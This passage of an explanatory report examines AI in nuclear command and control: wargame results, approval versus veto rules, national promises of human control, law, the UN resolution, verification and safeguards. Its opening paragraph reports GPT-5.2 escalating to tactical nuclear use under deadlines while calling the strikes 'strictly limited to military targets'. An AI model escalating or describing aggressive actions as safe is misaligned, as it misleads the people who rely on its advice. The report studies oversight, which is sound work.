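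GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on whether it faced a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all its games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of those against other models. A model that seemed cautious in tests without time pressure might therefore recommend something much more aggressive during a missile alert with nine minutes left. It might also make the recommendation sound safe. In one game GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets."

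The 95 percent figure is unreliable as a forecast. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game, so a model trying to win had a reason to escalate. In some scenarios, the models were also told that the opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same games, so it is unclear whether people would have been more restrained. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

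A real warning system would also use AI for a different job, such as classifying radar tracks, rather than to play a national leader trying to win territory. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a language model what to recommend, though the officer would probably give it different instructions from Payne's.

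### The case for decision support

AI could make human approval more meaningful by giving leaders more time. Suppose a leader has nine minutes to decide whether to order a launch, and officers spend four of them sorting and comparing sensor data. If software did that work in one minute, the leader would have eight minutes to decide instead of five. That could be enough time to wait for a radar reading or call the other country's leader. The benefit would disappear if the procedure required the leader to decide sooner.

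Software could also expose false alarms by checking each warning against other sensors. But Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have judged that false alarm real, because it came from a realistic training tape, which supplied the data expected from a real attack. His argument holds only if the software had no direct connection to the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing.

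Lin nevertheless supports many uses of AI, and suggests ways to tell which are less risky. A use is less risky if mistakes have small consequences, if people have time to review the output and if they can compare it with a known right answer. Risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if someone can limit the damage when the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on these tests. So does selecting targets in peacetime, as long as planners have time to check them. Selecting targets during an attack does badly because nobody has time to review the list. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control by helping to verify the identity of people who ask for access to nuclear weapons.

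The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published a case for a more ambitious use of AI. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, agrees that humans should decide on nuclear use and choose the targets, but he wants AI to predict how an adversary would respond to each American option. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

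Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, "it's irresponsible not to use them." This is reasonable up to a point, since officials already guess at these probabilities and may guess badly. But it is hard to find out whether the AI is better. To test a 10 percent estimate, researchers would need many comparable cases to see whether the event happened in about a tenth of them. No country has fought a war like the one in Peters's example. Success at forecasting elections or smaller conflicts would be some evidence of the AI's skill, but it might still fail in a nuclear crisis. Lin considers judgments about intent especially risky for AI because there is no clear right answer to compare them with.

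A model like this could still help planners find possibilities they had overlooked. It could list ways China might respond, with reasons, for officers to debate. But a figure such as 2 percent could end that debate, because it looks like a measurement.

Shanahan also sees benefits in AI, including better early warning and safer weapons. He and Peters agree that humans should make launch decisions, and Peters quotes him on the dangers of speeding up those decisions, but they disagree about AI advice. In 2025 Shanahan considered language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models may be less brittle, but it is still hard to trace why a model gave a particular answer, and a leader with only a few minutes could not do it.

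Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose judging the whole arrangement by its results instead of by whether it includes a human. Governments would set a maximum acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year. The idea comes from nuclear power regulation. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark that accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once per million years of reactor operation.

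Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram of what could follow from a single fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI produces a false report of an attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss 1 in 100 of these reports, officers pass on 1 in 10 of those that remain, and the leader approves a launch in 1 in 10 of the cases that reach him or her. Multiplying these gives one accidental launch in 100,000 years, a rate a hundred times the proposed limit. If the leader always follows the officers' advice, the leader's approval adds no protection, and the risk rises to one launch in 10,000 years.

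The method is useful because a government that uses it must state how much it expects a human check to achieve. But while engineers can use long records to estimate how often a reactor's pumps fail, there is no such record of leaders being asked to approve launches on false warnings. Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may be impossible to quantify with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees.

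### Approval compared with veto

If the human is silent, an approval rule blocks the launch and a veto rule permits it. The two rules therefore give different results when the person is undecided, dead or cut off. They give the same result when a well-informed person decides clearly and in time, and the communication links work.

Suppose the system reports an attack. Whether the report is true or false, the officer in charge judges it correctly by the deadline in 60 percent of cases, judges it wrongly in 10 percent, and is still undecided in 30 percent. The officer's command gets through only if the link to the missiles works. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the rules differ.

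| Chance that the missiles launch | Approval required | Veto only |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, link works 90% of the time | 9% | 46% |
| False alarm, link works 50% of the time | 5% | 70% |
| Real attack, link works 90% of the time | 54% | 91% |
| Real attack, link works 50% of the time | 30% | 95% |

With the same officer and the same link, a false alarm is about five times as likely to cause a launch under a veto as under approval. A worse link makes such a launch less likely under approval but more likely under a veto. Links are most likely to fail during a war, from bombing, jamming or cyberattack, and confusing warnings are also more likely then.

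The lower half of the table shows why a government that fears losing its leaders might still want a veto: an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing them or cutting their communication links. But a broken link could then turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. The early version of Perimeter, which Soviet designers dropped, had this weakness.

Psychology probably makes the veto weaker still. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people find harmful inaction less blameworthy than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If an officer hesitates to take responsibility, the missiles stay in their silos under an approval rule but launch under a veto rule. An officer who stops a launch also risks being the person who blocked the response to a real attack, while one who does nothing can say the system worked as designed.

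Existing experiments provide little evidence of how often people would fail to use a veto. In the airplane studies, nothing happened automatically if a participant failed to respond, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure failures to act without a prompt. The second Patriot shootdown is closer to the nuclear case, but it is a single accident.

The required human approval can come from someone outside the capital. With predelegation or letters of last resort, a commander or a submarine captain can approve a launch, and losing contact with the capital would not by itself cause one.

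## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised, in some form, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Some promises cover only the decision to fire, while others also cover the warning before it and the launch after it. None is legally binding between states, and no outsider can check whether governments keep them.

The American promise began with a 2021 recommendation from a commission that Congress had created to study AI and national security. The commission said the main nuclear powers should affirm that only humans can authorize nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he proposed a public statement ruling out AI for nuclear decisions and that Pentagon officials found the idea odd. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review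 almost because those officials had bigger things to worry about.

### The promises by state

Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) review it about every five years, and several governments made their promises in papers for that review. The table gives the key words of each statement, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

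| State | Date and occasion | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022, defense AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022, joint paper for the NPT review | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | November 2024, meeting of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
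| China | November 2025, white paper on arms control | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility", and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| United States | May 2026, report for the NPT review | A human always "in the loop", both for "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026, report for the NPT review | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership |
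| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Undated reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |
| Israel | No known promise | |
| North Korea | No known promise | |

Pakistan has accepted more than its UN reply suggests. In 2024 it joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats the language about "informing and executing" decisions.

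*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, October 2025), a report for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia and India have made statements since then. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for it to promise how it would control them. Under North Korea's 2022 law, a strike follows "automatically" if an attack endangers its command system, which seems to conflict with a promise of human control.

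### What each promise rules out

Suppose satellites report thirty missiles heading for a country's silos. Under the wording Biden and Xi agreed on, software could judge the warning, compile a target list and draft the order, as long as a human then decided whether to fire. Software could then send the order and launch the missiles without crews. The American, British and French paper of 2022 would require human involvement in judging the warning and in carrying out the launch, if these count as "critical" actions. Su and colleagues point out that no state has fully explained which actions it means.

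A broad promise is also harder to keep. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyze large streams of data. If some of that analysis reaches the president, AI is already helping inform nuclear decisions. This fits the American promise if officers can check the results, but less so if they only pass them on.

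The American wording also changed slightly in 2026. The 2022 posture review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the new report omits the quoted words. The promise may now be wider, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or narrower, because a single human somewhere in the process might satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation of the old policy.

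The next table tests the wordings against three kinds of system. The entries are interpretations, and no government has endorsed them.

| Promise | Machine targeting and firing | Automatic firing at human-chosen targets | A human who can only veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Probably ruled out |
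| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Ruled out | Probably ruled out | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | Ruled out | Probably ruled out | Unclear |
| Pakistan, undated | Ruled out | Probably ruled out | Unclear |
| Britain, June 2022 | Probably ruled out | Unclear | Unclear |
| China, 2025 | Probably ruled out | Unclear | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Probably ruled out | Unclear | Unclear |

It is hard to find any human control in an attack where a machine both picks the target and fires. If humans choose the targets and only the firing is automatic, a government could claim that its leader controlled the decision by approving the targets, setting the conditions for firing and switching the system on. "Human control over the decision" most naturally means that a human decides after the alarm sounds, but most of the promises aren't explicit about this.

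Russia's wording leaves the most room for an automated launch. If Perimeter has the automatic mode one of its developers has described, a president who switched it on would arguably have played a "decisive role". China's white paper calls for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", in a passage that doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A launch by a system that the leadership had approved would not be unauthorized.

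Whether a veto is enough for human control depends on what "control" means. Su and colleagues find general agreement in talks on autonomous conventional weapons that a human who can intervene has control. By that standard, an officer with nine minutes to stop a launch is in control of it. The phrase "in the loop" rules out this arrangement only if the government using it means that nothing fires until a human approves.

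Another gap concerns strikes after the first one. The American promise covers decisions to "initiate" and "terminate" nuclear use, but a war could include many strikes in between. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a human has to make the initial decision, but he expects leaders to delegate later ones, possibly to AI. In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, imagined a president approving one general option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would hit their targets. He stressed that no American nuclear weapon works this way today. The Biden and Xi wording would not clearly forbid such a weapon, because a human would have decided to use nuclear weapons.

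A government could close most of these gaps by promising that no nuclear weapon will launch unless a person orders that particular launch after the event that prompted it. This would rule out automatic triggers, however carefully a leader had set them up. It would also rule out systems that launch unless a person vetoes it, because failing to object is not the same as giving an order. A submarine captain could still act on a letter of last resort. To keep machines from choosing targets, the government would also have to promise that a person must approve each target.

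### American law

Congress put a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defense policy. The section states, as US policy, that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person must do, such as turning a key. Not objecting does not count, so the phrase addresses systems that give a person only a veto more clearly than most of the international promises do.

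The section has other weaknesses. It covers carrying out the president's decision but not the warnings and advice that lead to it. It also applies only to AI, so it would not cover an automatic launch system that works without AI. A lawyer could argue that a president who switches on an automatic system has taken the required positive action, although "in execution of" a decision more naturally refers to what people do after the decision. Most importantly, the section is a statement of policy about what "should" happen, and the quoted language neither bans a system nor sets a penalty.

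In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and other members of Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control. A ban on spending is easier to enforce than a statement of policy because officials need money to build anything. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended.

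A June 2026 draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee would forbid the military to use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is stronger than section 1638 because it is a prohibition and because the word "autonomy" should cover a simple electronic trigger as well as a neural network. But it would still allow software to choose nuclear targets and influence warnings of an attack. The draft has no legal force until both houses pass the same text and the president signs it.

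Section 1638 is the only commitment described here that is part of any country's law, and it requires little. The posture review and the reports to the NPT review are statements of policy, which a later president could withdraw without anyone else's approval. Vaddi says of the Biden and Xi statement, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". American diplomats worked on it for a couple of years, and the result was one sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

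### The UN resolution of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

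The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France thus opposed a demand very close to their own 2022 promise. They explained that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. The text mentions possible benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. McGuire's remarks to ChinaTalk show why these benefits in nuclear command matter to American officials. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning.

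The resolution's omission of AI's benefits does not fully explain a vote against it. Switzerland also wanted the text to say more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it voted in favor, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and it abstained. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to keep even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behavior. They may also have disliked the resolution's scope, since it calls for human control over whole command systems, not just over the decision to use a weapon.

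Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. Pakistan objected that the text ignored risks outside command systems and overlooked how differently nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose about them. The second point is serious for a country with a smaller arsenal, because describing its command system might reveal more of its weaknesses than a large power's description would.

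Supporters also had reservations. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition during negotiations, only for the nuclear states to "turn their back" anyway. Switzerland complained that the text did not address what ensuring human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but by early December news coverage had reported no follow-up vote. A separate resolution on military AI in general led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States voted against the military AI resolution, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation warning of a step toward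 "centralized control over a critical technology".

On December 4, 2026, the 75 members of a separate UN treaty to abolish nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The treaty binds only its members, none of which has nuclear weapons.

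### The 2026 treaty review and talks between the nuclear powers

At the 2026 NPT review, the United States and Russia restated their national policies, while France's report only referred back to its 2022 promise. The review did not lead to common rules. In July the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to put the principle of human control into practice.

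Without such discussions, two governments can use the same words to mean different things. Su and colleagues report that the Chinese term for NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. The American term also covers warning, planning and decision-making. If both governments promised to keep humans in control of NC3, the Chinese promise might leave out functions that American officials assumed it included.

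Governments also disagree about definitions. In its reply to the UN on military AI, Russia opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. The argument is correct, though it would also suit a government that wanted to avoid limits. The sensible response would be to negotiate definitions, but Russia has resisted discussing even the "forms and degree" of human involvement.

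The US government and its critics disagree about who is to blame for the lack of talks. In November 2025 the American delegate told the UN committee that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control. In a September 2026 editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either country since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risks and military AI at their summit in Washington that month.

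### Why compliance is hard to verify

Arms control has mostly dealt with countable objects. Satellites photograph silos and submarines, and under New START, which expired in February, American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases to check how many warheads a missile carried. Satellite photographs of a missile field can't show whether an officer or a program sends the launch order.

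An inspector would need to examine the software, wiring and operating procedures to determine whether a person or a computer sends the launch order. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow this, because the same information would show an enemy how to block or forge an order. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that making the promises real would require understanding how each country is bringing AI into its armed forces, which he called "a well-kept secret".

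Even with full access, an inspector could confirm human control only on the day of the inspection. If a program recommends a launch by sending a message to an officer's screen, engineers could let it fire by itself by also sending that message to the missiles. The change might take an afternoon. Some designs would not need new software. The 2024 American proposal for a "dead hand" included a switch between manual and automatic modes, so an inspector could find it set to manual in peacetime without learning how it would be set in a war.

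Technical methods could help a little. Inspectors could record a "hash" of a program, a short string of characters computed from its code. Almost any change to the code produces a different hash, so inspectors could check the hash again later and detect a change without reading the program. But the hash would not show whether the program was safe to begin with, or whether a different computer was connected to the missiles.

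Other evidence comes from purchasing records, military newspapers and retired officials. It can reveal a large project, such as the expansion of the Russian bunker in the Urals, but it rarely establishes how a system works. Even the Soviet officials who worked on Perimeter disagreed about how automatic it was.

A promise to keep humans in control may have some effect even if nobody can verify it. An officer asked to connect a warning system to the launch network could cite national policy as a reason to refuse, and a legislator could ask why the government was departing from it. Most governments also have their own reason to keep the promise, because a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation. The promise is least reassuring when it comes from a state that fears it could not retaliate without automation, because that state has the strongest motive to automate in secret.

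### Fail-safe reviews

Because states can't check one another's software, some proposals would have each state check its own through a fail-safe review. This is a comprehensive, independent examination of a country's nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The Pentagon completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that all nuclear-armed states need new reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but both assumptions may be wrong for AI. Developers of advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. AI also enters through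 intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so a review of the launch system alone would miss much of it.

Reviewers could test human control directly instead of checking whether a human is present. During an exercise, they might plant a false statement in an intelligence summary, such as a claim that an adversary's missile units have left their bases. They could then track whether it reaches the leader's screen, whether anyone notices that software wrote it, and whether two command posts treat it as independent confirmation of a warning.

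Such a review is the easiest of the proposals to adopt. It requires no treaty and reveals no secrets to a rival, so a government could start one at once. But its results would probably be secret, so other states would have to trust that the review was honest and that anyone acted on it. About thirty years separated the two American reviews, but a military network might receive new AI software several times a year, so someone would need to repeat the relevant tests after each major update.

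### Technical barriers

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that would block AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a research project, run with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley, that uses the term more broadly, for specific measures to reduce the dangers of AI in nuclear operations. The researchers plan to list measures, test them in exercises based on American procedures, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. The project has published its plans but no results.

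One possible barrier is a physical gap between the computers that assess warnings and the equipment that launches missiles. The computers could show information on a screen, but no cable or radio link would connect them to the launch equipment, which would respond only when people entered codes and turned keys. A fault in the warning software, or a hacker who had broken into it, could not then launch a missile directly.

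A gap in the hardware is harder to remove than a restriction in software. A state would have to rewire many launch sites, which takes longer than changing a setting and involves more people who might object or reveal the change. Inspectors might conceivably check a key switch at a launch site without seeing any secret software, although a hidden second connection would be hard to rule out.

Technical barriers are a good defense against a machine that fires on its own but a poor one against a machine that gives false information to the person in charge. If the screen wrongly shows a 94 percent chance of attack and the leader orders a launch because of it, the crews will enter the codes and turn the keys as intended.

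A state that wants a "dead hand", a system that can retaliate after its leaders are killed, would also reject barriers that rely on missile crews, since the command rockets in Russia's Perimeter system exist to launch missiles whose crews may be dead. It might still accept a barrier at an earlier point, between the sensors and the officers in the bunker.

### Reporting

The UN resolution urges nuclear-armed states to voluntarily tell other governments how they keep humans in control, as far as national security allows. Kimball wants military officials to be required to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, and wants independent auditors to check that they follow good practice.

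How much reports helped would depend on the questions governments were asked. Governments already made reassuring statements in their 2026 NPT reports, and more of these would add little. It would be more useful to ask whether any system can launch a nuclear weapon if every human does nothing, whether AI contributes to the attack assessment that the leader sees, and whether software proposes targets during a crisis. A government could answer each question yes or no without describing how its systems work.

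A state could lie, but a specific lie is riskier than a vague promise because a defector or a leaked document could expose it. Other governments would also learn something from a refusal to answer. Answering could also do harm, since a rival that learned a state had no automatic backup might think more seriously about killing that state's leaders.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states could identify which features of AI systems they find destabilizing. This may be more productive than trying again to define human control. American and Chinese officials could probably agree that neither side should let software order a launch, even if they don't settle what "meaningful" human control means.

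### Longer decision times

The remaining proposal, from Kimball, is to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would lower the risk of miscalculation. A leader with a day to decide can question an assessment, wait for data from other sensors and call the adversary. There is also much less reason to automate a decision that isn't urgent.

Storing warheads away from missiles would be easier to verify than any promise about software. If a country kept its warheads a day's drive from its missiles, inspectors could confirm that the missiles were empty, and no program could launch a nuclear strike within minutes, whatever its settings. The delay would also be much longer than the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which were all over in little more than half an hour.

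Military planners object that warheads in a few storage sites would be easier to destroy than warheads spread across hundreds of silos. In a crisis, each side might rush to put its warheads back on its missiles, and whichever finished first would be tempted to strike before the other was ready. Submarines at sea could not store their warheads elsewhere, so such a rule would apply mainly to missiles on land.

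A milder version would leave the warheads in place and give up only the plan to fire before an attack lands. It would avoid the race to rearm, but nobody could verify it, because the plan exists only in documents and officers' training. Governments show little interest in either version. Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning plans seem to be holding to them more firmly, but the researchers think a shared fear of acting on a false AI-generated warning might give those states a reason to talk.
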